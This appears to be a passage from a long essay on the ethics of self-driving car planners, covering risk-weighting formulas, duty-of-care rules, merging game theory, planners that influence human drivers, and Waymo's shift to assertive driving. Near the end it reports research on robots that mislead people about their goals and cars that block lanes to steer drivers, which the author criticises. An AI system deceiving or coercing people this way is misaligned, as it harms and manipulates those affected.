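
The formula, in the version that Geisslinger and colleagues posted in July 2022, is

risk cost = *w*₁ × *B* + *w*₂ × *E* + *w*₃ × *M* − *w*₁ × *S*

(A later version has *B* again in place of *S*. This must be a misprint, because the first and last terms would cancel out.)

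The minus sign means the planner gives less weight to the risk of people who caused the danger. Road users can be responsible because they broke a traffic rule, for example, or ran into someone from behind. Drivers also get a small *r* just for using a heavy vehicle. Geisslinger and colleagues hope the reduced weight will discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of self-driving cars just because they know the cars will stop. They concede responsibility can be very hard to judge, since a person who runs into the road may be careless or may be fleeing an attacker.

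### Three ways to pass a cyclist

The principles can disagree even in a simple case. A car with one passenger is about to overtake a cyclist on a narrow road, and another car is coming the other way. The self-driving car can pass close to the cyclist at normal speed, with a 10 in a million chance of a collision and a harm of 0.6 to the cyclist. It can pass wide, across the centre line, with a 5 in a million chance of a head-on crash and a harm of 0.8 to both the passenger and the oncoming driver. Or it can pass close but slowly. It then spends longer beside the cyclist, so let the chance of a collision be 30 in a million, but the harm only 0.3. Multiplying gives these risks, in millionths:

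| Plan | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total | Average difference | Worst harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass close | 0 | 6 | 0 | **6** | 4 | 0.6 |
| Pass wide | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | **2.7** | 0.8 |
| Pass slowly | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 6 | **0.3** |

A car that minimises total risk passes the cyclist closely. A car that distributes risk equally passes wide, because two people then share the risk, although the total is higher. A car that avoids the worst harm passes slowly, which creates the most total risk and places all of it on the cyclist.

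Giving the principles equal weights doesn't settle the matter fairly, because they are on very different scales. The first two are in millionths, while the worst harm is a number like 0.6, which the exponent γ is meant to shrink. With equal weights, the car passes slowly when γ = 24 but passes close when γ = 25. A technical constant that the public is unlikely to debate can therefore determine how much risk the cyclist bears.

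Suppose the oncoming driver is speeding, and the software sets that driver's responsibility at 0.6. Only 40% of that driver's risk should then count towards the total, so the total for passing wide drops from 8 to 5.6. This is less than the 6 for passing close, so a car that minimises the adjusted total now crosses the centre line.

But the printed formula doesn't produce this result, because it divides the total risk by *n* but not the responsibility term. With three road users, the speeding driver's risk is added with a weight of one third in the first term and subtracted with a weight of 0.6 in the last. The net weight is negative, so the car would lower its cost by putting that driver in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues say that their planner never tries to raise a responsible person's risk for no benefit. To match that claim, the formula has to divide both terms by *n*.

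The car could also stay behind the cyclist, a fourth option that the example leaves out. If the cap is 1 in a million, all three ways of passing exceed it, and the car waits. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate their cap with a case like this. The principles for distributing risk only matter once someone has decided that passing is worth the risk.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which has no term for risk. They ran all three through 2,000 simulated scenarios from Europe, the United States and China, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. Since most risks were close to zero, they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users.

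The standard planner produced the highest risks for everyone. The ethical planner exposed the car to about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed others to clearly less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The harm in the simulated crashes mostly followed the same pattern, but there were few crashes, and the total harm to people outside the car was similar for the ethical and selfish planners.

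The Munich group later repeated the test with weights from an online survey of 247 people, most of them men. On average, their answers implied a weight of 53% for total risk, 35% for worst harm and 12% for equality. The group also tried each principle alone. The table adds up the harm over all 2,000 scenarios:

| Planner | Own car | Everyone else | Of these, pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
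| Standard | 12.3 | 16.4 | 7.8 | 28.7 |
| Selfish | 9.0 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 15.5 |
| Survey weights | 9.5 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 15.2 |
| Total risk only | 9.3 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 14.9 |
| Equality only | 14.7 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 20.2 |
| Worst harm only | 16.3 | 11.7 | 5.1 | 27.9 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the planner with survey weights more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists while raising the harm to its own car by about 6%, which seems a good trade. But a planner that simply minimised total risk did nearly as well for pedestrians and cyclists and slightly better for everyone together. Most of the benefit seems to come from counting other people's risk at all, and the extra principles add little. Using only the equality principle protects pedestrians and cyclists best but greatly increases the harm to the car. Using only the worst-harm principle is barely better than ignoring risk, presumably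 because it makes the car avoid very unlikely severe crashes even when that means risking likelier mild ones.

These tests give little evidence of how the planner would perform on a real road. The other traffic never reacted to the car, as in the NAVSIM benchmark, so Geisslinger and colleagues could not test the responsibility principle. In their own test they weighted the other principles equally, only as an example, and left the real weights and the cap for society to decide. The planner accounts for uncertainty about what other people will do, but not for the chance that the car has failed to see someone.

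Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded to the planner in the same journal, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. One criticism in the debate that followed is that the planner takes some principles out of their original context, and that they can directly oppose each other. The cyclist example supports the second point. I don't think this objection is fatal, since people's moral principles conflict too, but it does mean that the ethics of the planner's decisions depend mostly on the weights.

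### Keeping uninvolved people out of it

Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford, rejects this kind of weighing. In the Stanford HAI interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he argues that drivers already have a social contract, made up of traffic law and how courts interpret it. Its core is a duty of care to everyone else on the road. If someone breaks that duty, for example by running a red light, he says the car should do everything physically possible to avoid hitting them, "without dragging anybody else into it".

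Gerdes developed this view with engineers at Ford. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out three rules in order of priority:

1. Keep the duty of care to all road users.
2. Actively avoid harm.
3. Follow the traffic code.

Suppose a bicycle suddenly enters a self-driving car's lane. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car should cross a double yellow line to avoid the cyclist, because avoiding harm ranks above the traffic code. If another car is coming the other way, the self-driving car must not swerve into its path, because that would breach its duty to the oncoming driver. It has to brake and do what it can within its own lane, even if it calculates that a collision with the oncoming car would do less harm.

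One argument for this is that people who follow the rules should be able to rely on them. Another is that the calculation is too uncertain to act on: nobody can foresee how everyone will react or what a particular impact will do. Minimising harm can also punish people for being careful. D'Amato and colleagues repeat a well-known example by Patrick Lin, in which a car that must hit one of two cyclists picks the one with a helmet, who is more likely to survive. (The Munich planner would not do this, because its harm formula doesn't include helmets.)

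Both approaches let the person who created the danger bear more of the risk. The Munich planner gives that person's risk less weight, while Gerdes gives it full weight but limits what the car may do to protect them. His approach is harsher when the harms are very unequal. If the car could save a child by scraping the side of an oncoming car at low speed, I think most people would want it to, including most oncoming drivers, but a rule against involving anyone else seems to forbid it.

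His approach also gives less guidance on ordinary driving. A car between a truck and a cyclist can shift its position slightly without breaching any duty of care, and the law doesn't specify which position is better. In software, Gerdes turns the duty of care into safety margins around the car. D'Amato and colleagues note that even a "reasonable and prudent" following distance has to be expressed as a number. Margins of 1.5 metres beside a cyclist and 1 metre beside a truck, for example, distribute risk between the cyclist and the passenger, much as the Munich weights do.

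Gerdes argues in *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles* that society has already answered how safe is safe enough through what it requires of human drivers. This legal standard has an advantage over weights chosen by engineers, because legislators and courts are accountable to the public. But the law requires reasonable care from a driver who makes one decision at a time, and legislators and courts have had little reason to consider a half-metre shift that a whole fleet repeats a billion times.

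### The view from the other car

A car can be confident that a manoeuvre is safe when the people around it are not. If it overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead, it may know exactly where both cars are, while the other driver gets no warning. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, built a planner that estimates risk from both sides. For each nearby road user, it calculates the expected severity of a collision for the car, given what the car doesn't know about them, and the expected severity for them, given what they don't know about the car. It can then minimise its own risk (egoistic), the others' risk (altruistic), or the average of the two (collective):

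collective risk cost = (egoistic risk cost + altruistic risk cost) ÷ 2

Tolksdorf and colleagues tested all three versions in 683 simulated scenarios at T-junctions, at merges and on an American highway. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version increased the risk to the car by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. At the T-junctions, it covered only about 1% less distance.

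The altruistic version, which disregards its own passengers, did worst on overall risk. It put its own car in much more danger than the collective version, which counts everybody, without consistently making others much safer. At the T-junctions, it covered up to 11% less distance than the egoistic car and came closer to other vehicles on average.

The collective car's behavior also depended on how predictable it was to other drivers. In one merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when they could easily tell what it would do, but slowed down and took a larger gap behind them when they were less certain.

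Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the Munich planner for using only the car's own view of risk and for ignoring differences in severity. The second criticism seems wrong, since the Munich harm formula gives a cyclist and a passenger very different values for the same collision. The new element in their planner is the other person's uncertainty, which is harder to interpret than severity. A collision happens to both parties or to neither, so one driver's uncertainty can change its probability only if it changes how somebody drives. The other vehicles in these simulations never reacted to the car, so part of the measured reduction in risk may be a reduction in the danger other drivers would believe they were in. That has some value, but it isn't the same as fewer injuries. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, at low, moderate or high, because good models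 of it hardly exist yet.

### What buyers want

Companies sell self-driving cars and rides to passengers. Passengers have a personal incentive to ride in cars that protect them at all costs, according to *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan that Geisslinger and colleagues cite. This gives manufacturers a reason to build planners that put passengers' safety ahead of other people's, and cyclists and pedestrians then bear the extra risk.

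According to the collective-risk figures, someone who switches from an egoistic car to a collective one takes on about 8% more risk from their own car's choices, while all the benefit goes to other people. If everyone else switches, that person gains because the cars around them impose 8% to 22% less risk. This creates a dilemma, since each buyer may prefer the egoistic car whatever others do, even if nearly everyone would be safer with only collective cars on the road. People who mostly walk or cycle would gain the most, but they aren't the ones buying the cars.

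A shared rule could solve this, for example a legal limit on how much more weight a planner may give to its own passengers than to people outside the car. A company would lose few sales by following the rule if its competitors had to follow it too. Regulators would have to check compliance by observing how the cars drive, because a company could meet the limit on paper and still put its passengers first by having its cars leave less room beside cyclists than beside trucks.

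## How defensive and offensive driving differ in what they value

Defensive drivers leave room for other people's mistakes and give way when in doubt. Offensive drivers take gaps, go first, and count on others to adapt. Designers rarely specify either style in a car's objective, but the weights they choose produce one or the other. A car drives more defensively if its objective penalizes risk heavily compared with delay. It drives more offensively if the objective includes its own passengers' delay but not the delay and discomfort the car causes other people.

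A defensive car is not necessarily considerate. If its objective covers only its passengers' safety, it may wait minutes for a perfect gap in traffic, regardless of how many cars are waiting behind it.

### Five settings

Five settings describe most of a car's style, and anyone could measure them from the roadside. The values here are illustrations, not any company's figures:

| Setting | Defensive | Offensive | Who gains and who pays if the car is more offensive |
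| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headway | 3 seconds | 1 second | Drivers behind get more road. Passengers and people in front bear more risk. |
| Smallest gap accepted when turning across traffic | 8 seconds | 5 seconds | Passengers and the queue behind save time. Oncoming drivers may have to brake. |
| Yielding | Gives way unless it clearly has priority | Goes unless the other driver clearly has priority | Passengers save time and the other driver loses it. |
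| Braking and acceleration | Up to 2 m/s² | Up to 4 m/s² | Passengers save time but get a rougher ride. Drivers behind get less warning. |
| Speed | A little slower than traffic | A little faster than traffic | Passengers save time. Everyone nearby bears more risk. |

Headway is the gap to the car in front divided by the following car's speed. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) uses it alongside time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, 30 metres behind one travelling at 25, has a headway of one second and a time to collision of six seconds. If both cars travel at 30, the time to collision is infinite however short the headway, so an objective that uses only time to collision to measure danger doesn't penalise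 tailgating.

Tailgating saves passengers almost no time. A car that follows one second behind the car ahead instead of three arrives two seconds earlier, whether the trip takes ten minutes or two hours. The main benefits are that more cars fit in the lane and fewer drivers cut in.

The gap a car accepts when it turns matters much more for its journey time. Suppose oncoming cars pass at random, with *q* cars per second on average, and the car needs a gap of *T* seconds. Its average wait is

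wait = (e^(*q* × *T*) − 1) ÷ *q* − *T*

which gives:

| Oncoming traffic | 5-second gap | 8-second gap | 12-second gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 cars an hour | 3 seconds | 9 seconds | 26 seconds |
| 1,200 cars an hour | 8 seconds | 32 seconds | 149 seconds |

Real traffic comes in bunches, so these figures are rough. But the wait grows exponentially with the gap, and a setting that causes little delay on a quiet road can block a lane in rush hour.

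### Assertive or aggressive

Waymo, like many others, calls the milder form of offensive driving "assertive." Nearly everyone wants to allow assertive driving and forbid aggressive driving, so the line between them matters. One reasonable test is what the other driver has to do in response. For example, a merge is assertive if the driver behind eases off the accelerator, but aggressive if that driver has to brake hard or swerve.

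Suppose a car doing 20 metres per second merges in front of a driver doing 25, who takes one second to respond. If the car merges 30 metres ahead, the driver has to brake at only 0.5 m/s². At 10 metres this rises to 2.5 m/s², and at 7 metres to more than 6 m/s², which is emergency braking. A driver who takes a second and a half to respond has to brake at 5 m/s² for the 10-metre merge and can't avoid a crash after the 7-metre one. Whether a merge is assertive or aggressive can therefore depend on how attentive the other driver is, which the car may not be able to detect.

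According to Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, Mobileye's RSS rules, described above, oblige a car to avoid aggressive driving but permit it to drive assertively. They translated some of the rules into deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and permissions, and deduced that a car may facilitate an accident without breaking the rules. They conclude that RSS needs further refinement.

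The line between defensive and offensive driving also varies from place to place. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites the sociologist Dale Dannefer, who described informal norms for following distance, merging and right of way. Some sociologists attribute certain crashes to people from different groups reading the same situation differently because their norms differ, without anyone being especially reckless. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, give the example of Germany, where drivers customarily let others merge onto a motorway. A car that relied on being let in would seem normal there but pushy in a country without that custom. No single braking limit can account for these differences, because people may resent a broken custom even if they had plenty of room.

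### Is defensive driving safer?

Defensive driving is the safe choice at least for headway. A car with a long gap ahead can brake gently when something happens, which also protects whoever is behind it.

Sudden braking, however, can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose two cars are doing 50 km/h with a one-second headway, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 3 m/s², the two never get closer than about 8 metres. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the driver behind hits it at about 40 km/h. Braking that hard may be worth the risk to avoid a child in the road, but not to avoid a plastic bag.

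Driving slowly has a similar effect. In a lane that carries 1,200 cars an hour at 110 km/h, about 330 cars an hour would catch up with a car driving at 80 km/h, and each would have to brake or change lanes. If the slower car drove at 100 km/h, only about 110 cars an hour would catch up with it.

Hesitation can also mislead people. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted RSS to produce agile driving because they thought an overly defensive car would confuse other drivers and block traffic. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, cite an analysis which found that human drivers had rear-ended the self-driving car in 57% of the California crashes it covered. They say many of these crashes happened because the driver behind didn't anticipate what the car did. This is plausible, but the percentage is weak evidence for it without a figure for ordinary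 cars on the same roads. The percentage also dates from 2018, and today's self-driving cars drive differently.

So a car's safety can't be judged by a single measure of how defensive it is. A car that keeps long headways and turns decisively is probably safer for everyone than one that follows closely and hesitates at junctions.

### A merging game

Style also affects how other people behave. Suppose a self-driving car and another driver reach a merge at the same moment, and each can yield or go. The table gives the outcomes in points, with the car's score first:

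| | Other driver yields | Other driver goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Car yields** | −1, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Car goes** | 0, −2 | −1,000, −1,000 |

If both cars yield, each loses a little time hesitating. If only one yields, it loses more time and the other loses none. If both go, they crash. Game theorists call this a game of chicken.

If the car always yields, the other driver scores 0 by going and −1 by yielding, so other drivers always go and the car scores −2 at every merge. If the car always goes, the other driver scores −2 by yielding and −1,000 by going, so other drivers always yield. Each side therefore does best if the other believes it will go.

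The car could try to make people yield by going occasionally. Say it goes with probability *p*. The other driver can expect −1,000 × *p* from going, and −1 × (1 − *p*) − 2 × *p*, or −1 − *p*, from yielding. These are equal when

1,000 × *p* = 1 + *p*

which gives *p* = 1/999. A car that goes slightly more often than once in 999 merges gives a self-interested driver a reason to yield.

But the threat works only if the car carries it out. If people keep going anyway, one merge in 999 ends in a crash. If the other drivers also go at random once in 999 merges, the crash rate is 1 in 998,001. A fleet that merges a million times a day would crash about 1,000 times a day in the first case and about once a day in the second. A company would find it very hard to defend a car that crashed on purpose to maintain its reputation.

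A loss of 1,000 points is also far too small for a serious crash. If a point is three seconds of delay and a crash is as bad as a year of delay, the car has to go only about once in 10 million merges. A driver who ignores the threat still loses a little over 1 point per merge on average, because each crash is so much worse. The car can therefore carry out the threat less often when crashes are worse, but the expected harm needed to deter people stays about the same.

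The total delay in this game is 2 points whether both drivers yield or only one does, so the car's style mostly determines who waits. In real traffic, two drivers who keep waving each other through may wait longer, and then a little assertiveness saves time for both. Priority rules solve the problem much better than random threats, because both drivers know in advance who should go. The game is most relevant where the rules are unclear or people ignore them, as at the four-way stop where Google's car got stuck.

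### Do people exploit cautious cars?

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies the same reasoning to pedestrians, using game theory to analyse who yields at a crosswalk. According to the University of California, Santa Cruz, where Adam Millard-Ball is an environmental studies professor, pedestrians and drivers already play chicken at crosswalks. A pedestrian who steps out usually gets to cross, but has to consider that the driver may not stop. Self-driving cars are designed to avoid risk, so in Millard-Ball's model pedestrians can step out in front of them with impunity.

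The model depends on a difference between human drivers and software. "Pedestrians are much better at playing chicken than computers," Millard-Ball says in *Dear Reader*. Human drivers carry out the threat in the merging game unintentionally, because some are drunk or looking at a phone. Pedestrians wait because of this small chance of being hit. If a car reliably stops, they lose that reason to wait.

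Millard-Ball thinks self-driving cars could make city neighbourhoods better for walking, but would be slow there, which might put people off using them. In a blog post about the research, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), he imagines Manhattan, San Francisco and downtown Phoenix in 2050, gridlocked and full of self-driving cars.

Millard-Ball acknowledges that the prediction requires pedestrians to recognise a self-driving car, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell*. As long as people can't tell which cars have a human driver, they may wait to make sure a car has noticed them. This matters less for robotaxis with roof sensors, which are easy to recognise, than for private cars that look ordinary.

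Pedestrians also have to trust the car a great deal. Suppose stepping out saves someone 10 seconds, and they consider being hit as bad as losing 10 years. They should step out only if the chance of being hit is below about 1 in 30 million. A cautious objective doesn't guarantee this, because the sensors can miss a person, and no car can stop for someone who steps out too close. Few pedestrians calculate like this, and many already take larger risks with human drivers, but the example suggests that people will exploit the cars only as far as they trust the sensors and brakes.

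Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Ghost Driver*, tested how people on the street react to a car with no visible driver. They hid a driver inside a car-seat costume and trained the driver to imitate an autonomous system. Sixty-seven people encountered the car at a crosswalk or a traffic circle. The encounters mostly went smoothly, and problems arose mainly when the car behaved unexpectedly. People did not rush to take advantage of it. However, a single encounter is a poor test of Millard-Ball's prediction, because people would need time to learn that a car always yields, and they may be especially careful around one that seems empty.

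Repeated encounters with a self-driving car change how people drive. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) had people share a simulated road with one 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car earned points for slowing the person down and lost points for collisions. Forty-five people took part online, choosing their moves from a menu, and ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals. At first they often yielded. By the end, the online participants passed the car more often, and those with a steering wheel got farther along the road in the same time. The roundabout was an exception online. People rarely yielded there even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had priority.

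The ten drivers had practised without the self-driving car until they reached expert scores, so their improvement probably came from learning about the car rather than the simulator. The experiment shows that people learn to get around a predictable car, but because this car was pushy, it doesn't show that they exploit a cautious one. The drivers also stood to lose only points in a crash.

At the four-way stop in 2009, other drivers kept going ahead of a car that waited for them, but they may have been driving as they always did. A better test of exploitation would compare how often people step out or cut in front of robotaxis and ordinary cars on the same streets, and track the difference over months as residents get used to the robotaxis.

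### Cars that nudge

A car can also influence people without threatening to crash. If it moves first and the other driver sees this in time, that driver's best reply is to yield. In the merging game, the car then scores 0 and the other driver scores −2.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built this idea into a planner. Like Trautman's robots in crowds, it forecasts how people will respond to its own movements. Sadigh and colleagues thought that planners that only keep out of other drivers' way make cars defensive and hard to read. Their planner chooses the plan *c* that maximises

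*R*(*c*, *h*(*c*))

where *R* is the car's reward and *h*(*c*) is what the planner expects the human driver to do in response to *c*. To predict *h*(*c*), it assumes that the driver also maximises a reward, a weighted sum of terms such as keeping distance from other cars and from the edges of the road. The weights came from people driving in a simulator, through inverse reinforcement learning. This method looks for the weights under which the driving a person actually did would score well.

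In a lane change, a planner that treats the human-driven car as a moving obstacle waits and merges behind it. With the new method, the planner merges ahead because it predicts that the human will brake. It also blocked two lanes to get a driver to move into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get a driver to go first. The optimisation produced these manoeuvres, which nobody had programmed, because the predicted human responses earned the car a higher reward.

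*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version in which the car also tests what kind of driver it is facing. For example, it could inch forward at an intersection and use the driver's reaction to estimate how attentive they are. This addresses the problem with the 10-metre merge, since the car can check for distraction before it relies on someone to brake. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes a car that gives up a merge if the other driver seems distracted. Sadigh argues that cars that plan this way are more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer.

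The user studies support the basic effect, but they were small and very unlike real traffic. According to Scarì and colleagues, one study by Sadigh's group had eight participants, who saw the road from above on a screen. The group mostly compared average paths by eye and recorded whether people yielded.

The planner can also be only as good as its prediction of the other driver, and Siebinga and colleagues found serious problems with that prediction. They rebuilt the 2016 driver model and trained it on lane changes that drones had filmed on German motorways. For 41% of the 5,581 lane changes, the training found no usable weights. That left 3,279 simulated drivers, which they put back into the same scenes they had learned from, with perfect knowledge of where the surrounding cars would go. All the real drivers had changed lanes safely. The simulated ones did this:

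| Behaviour | Share of simulated drivers |
| --- | --- |
| Changed lanes, like the real driver | 40.2% |
| Hit another vehicle | 26.7% |
| Stayed in the lane | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

This tested only the driver model, not the whole planner. The rebuilt model also planned only a fifth of a second ahead, which may explain some of the crashes. Still, a car that merges because it expects someone to brake needs much better predictions than these. Wrong predictions do less harm to a defensive planner, because it doesn't need the other driver to cooperate.

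### Measuring how selfish a driver is

Schwarting and colleagues tried to improve the predictions by estimating how much each driver cares about others. They borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which expresses this as an angle φ:

utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the other driver's reward

At 0° the driver is egoistic and counts only their own reward. At 45° the driver is prosocial and weighs both drivers' rewards equally, and at 90° the driver is altruistic and counts only the other driver's reward. At −45° the driver is competitive and wants a larger reward than the other driver.

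Suppose a driver in the merging game knows that the other driver will yield. Going then has a utility of −2 × sin φ, and yielding has −cos φ − sin φ. Going is better whenever sin φ is less than cos φ, which is true for any angle between −45° and 45°. Even a driver who isn't hostile, but values the other's time slightly less than their own, will therefore take advantage of a car that always yields.

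Schwarting and colleagues tested the idea on 92 merges from recordings of a busy highway in the United States. Their software learned a reward function from the recordings, predicted each driver's path for a range of angles, and picked the angle that best fitted what the driver had done so far. It also treated the merge as a game in which everyone responds to everyone else, so no driver automatically gets to lead, unlike in Sadigh's planner. The errors below are average squared errors in position, compared with a baseline that assumes the other cars just keep to their lanes:

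| Method | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 1.00 |
| Game with egoistic drivers | 0.95 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each driver | 0.82 |
| Game with an angle updated during the merge | 0.75 |

The typical error, measured as distance, fell by about 13%. The 25% improvement is in squared error, which exaggerates the difference.

The angle seems to describe the situation at least as much as the driver. In one recorded merge, the driver in the main lane was egoistic at first, became more prosocial after a few seconds and dropped back to let the other car in, then closed the gap and became egoistic again. The driver's character presumably didn't change twice in one merge. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others, but a driver whose lane is about to end has to push in whatever their character. The measure also needs separate rewards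 for each driver, which is difficult because, as *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) points out, avoiding a collision benefits both.

This may not matter much for prediction. A car waiting to turn left only needs to predict whether the next oncoming driver will slow down. In one simulation, the self-driving car let two egoistic drivers pass and turned in front of a third, altruistic one, who had slowed to make room. Without that prediction, it might have waited for the road to clear.

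Somebody also has to choose the self-driving car's own angle. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that the user could set it, or that it could change with the situation, becoming more competitive during merges. If passengers can set it, they can make the car more selfish at other drivers' expense.

### Influence without consent

The drivers whom these cars influence never agreed to be influenced. A common reply is that all driving influences other people. Someone who edges into a lane wants the driver behind to slow down, and nobody asks for permission. A planner affects other drivers even if it ignores that effect, so Sadigh has a good case for predicting the effect and using it to make driving safer.

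That justifies predicting how people will respond, but not every use of the prediction. Under the first section's weighted sum, a planner that predicts people's reactions can save its own passengers time by making everyone else wait. According to *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), planners based on game theory were starting to make cars more aggressive. The paper proposes adding courtesy to the objective, and reports that courtesy also helps explain how people drive. With a courtesy term, the planner would still merge ahead of someone when this saves its passengers a lot of time and inconveniences the other driver only slightly, but not when it saves them little time and inconveniences the other driver a lot.

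Some researchers want to influence drivers to benefit traffic as a whole. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) proposes that self-driving cars steer human drivers into arrangements that let more cars use the road, and acknowledges that optimising the car's reward can "manipulate" what people do. In the simulations of *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a self-driving car first tests how fast the driver behind wants to go. If that speed is above a cutoff (23 metres per second, or 83 km/h, in the example), the car moves up beside a wide gap in the next lane and then brakes to block the driver, who changes lanes.

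The blocked driver may end up in a better lane, and traffic may flow better. But the car has slowed down only to make someone move, which most people would find aggressive in a human driver. The company that chose the cutoff has also decided how fast other people may drive in that lane, which is normally up to the authorities.

A useful test is whether the influence would still work if the other driver understood it. Inching forward at a junction passes because it works by showing people that the car is about to go. Backing up to let someone else go first also passes. But blocking a lane works even on a driver who understands it and objects, so the other driver should also have a safe and reasonable way to refuse. When a car signals and edges over, for example, the other driver can refuse by speeding up slightly or staying put, as long as the car will then abandon the merge.

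One proposal by Sagheb and colleagues fails the first test outright. People learned to get around their predictable car, so the researchers looked for ways to make robots harder to anticipate. One was to add small random variations that don't cause collisions, another was to reward the robot for varying its movements between encounters, and a third was to have the robot mislead people about its goals, such as whether it is trying to avoid a collision. An experiment in which delivery drones crossed people's paths 25 times suggested that unpredictable behaviour helped the robot keep its influence.

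A car that did this would be bluffing with the threat from the merging game. People would yield because they thought it might hit them, although it would always stop. This avoids the deliberate crashes, but a frightened driver may swerve into someone else. The bluff would also fail once people learned that the car always stops, and a company that wants its cars on the road has to tell regulators and passengers that they always stop.

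## What Waymo, Tesla and the law have chosen

Waymo's cars once yielded so readily that drivers in a hurry hated getting stuck behind them. If a Waymo and another car reached a stop sign together, the Waymo waited, and it reliably let other drivers in. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, Wall Street Journal, 2025) reported that this had changed. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the newspaper that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive become disruptive.

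This reason is sensible, because a car that waits too long holds up everyone behind it, and the merging game suggests that other drivers will learn to go first. One regular passenger told Bindley they had been stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. The passenger now says Waymos get around downtown at least as well as Uber drivers but sometimes pass other cars uncomfortably closely.

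Ludwick gives nearly the same example as the delivery van in the first section. Drivers aren't supposed to cross a double yellow line, but they also shouldn't obstruct traffic. A person stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would cross the line to get around it, and Waymo's cars now do too.

The driving principles that Gerdes developed with Ford's engineers also let a car cross a double yellow line, but to avoid hurting someone rather than to save time. Ludwick instead justifies crossing by appealing to a conflict between two traffic rules. This argument works well when a queue has formed behind the car. On an otherwise empty street, a waiting car obstructs nobody, so the only reason left to cross is to save its passenger time.

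### The complaints

People have complained about several things Waymos do. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo after seeing it make a U-turn in front of a no-U-turn sign. Another Waymo set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. A driver saw two Waymos weave between lanes in a tunnel. People have also reported Waymos rolling through stop signs, although Waymo says it designs them to stop completely.

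These stories don't show how often the cars do such things, or whether Waymo intended them. Ludwick wouldn't comment on specific incidents. The U-turn may have been a mistake about the sign, and failing to signal makes a car harder to predict without saving it any time.

One pedestrian complained that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as they had passed in front of it in a crosswalk. This may have been safe, because the car had detected the pedestrian, who was walking out of its path. It also wasn't aggressive by the test in the previous section, since the pedestrian didn't have to respond. But people on foot can't check what a car has detected, and crash statistics don't count the harm of being startled by one.

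The San Bruno officers could not ticket the Waymo car because California law gave them no way to cite a car without a driver. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, officers can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company instead.

### Waymo's safety record

When Bindley's article appeared, Waymo had driven about 100 million miles without a human driver and reported 91% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had. In September 2026, it reported a 95% reduction over the more than 270 million miles driven by the end of June, and an 82% reduction in crashes with any injury. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists.

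Waymo also publishes how many crashes these percentages represent, so we can work out roughly how many there were:

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% |

The largest percentage therefore depends on about three crashes. With so few, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%. Even the low end would be a very large improvement, but the rise from 91% to 95% is not evidence that the cars became safer as they became more assertive. If the human rate stayed the same, Waymo had about two serious crashes in the first 100 million miles and one in the next 170 million. Even if the risk per mile never changed, there would be about a 30% chance of at least two of the three crashes falling in the first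 100 million miles.

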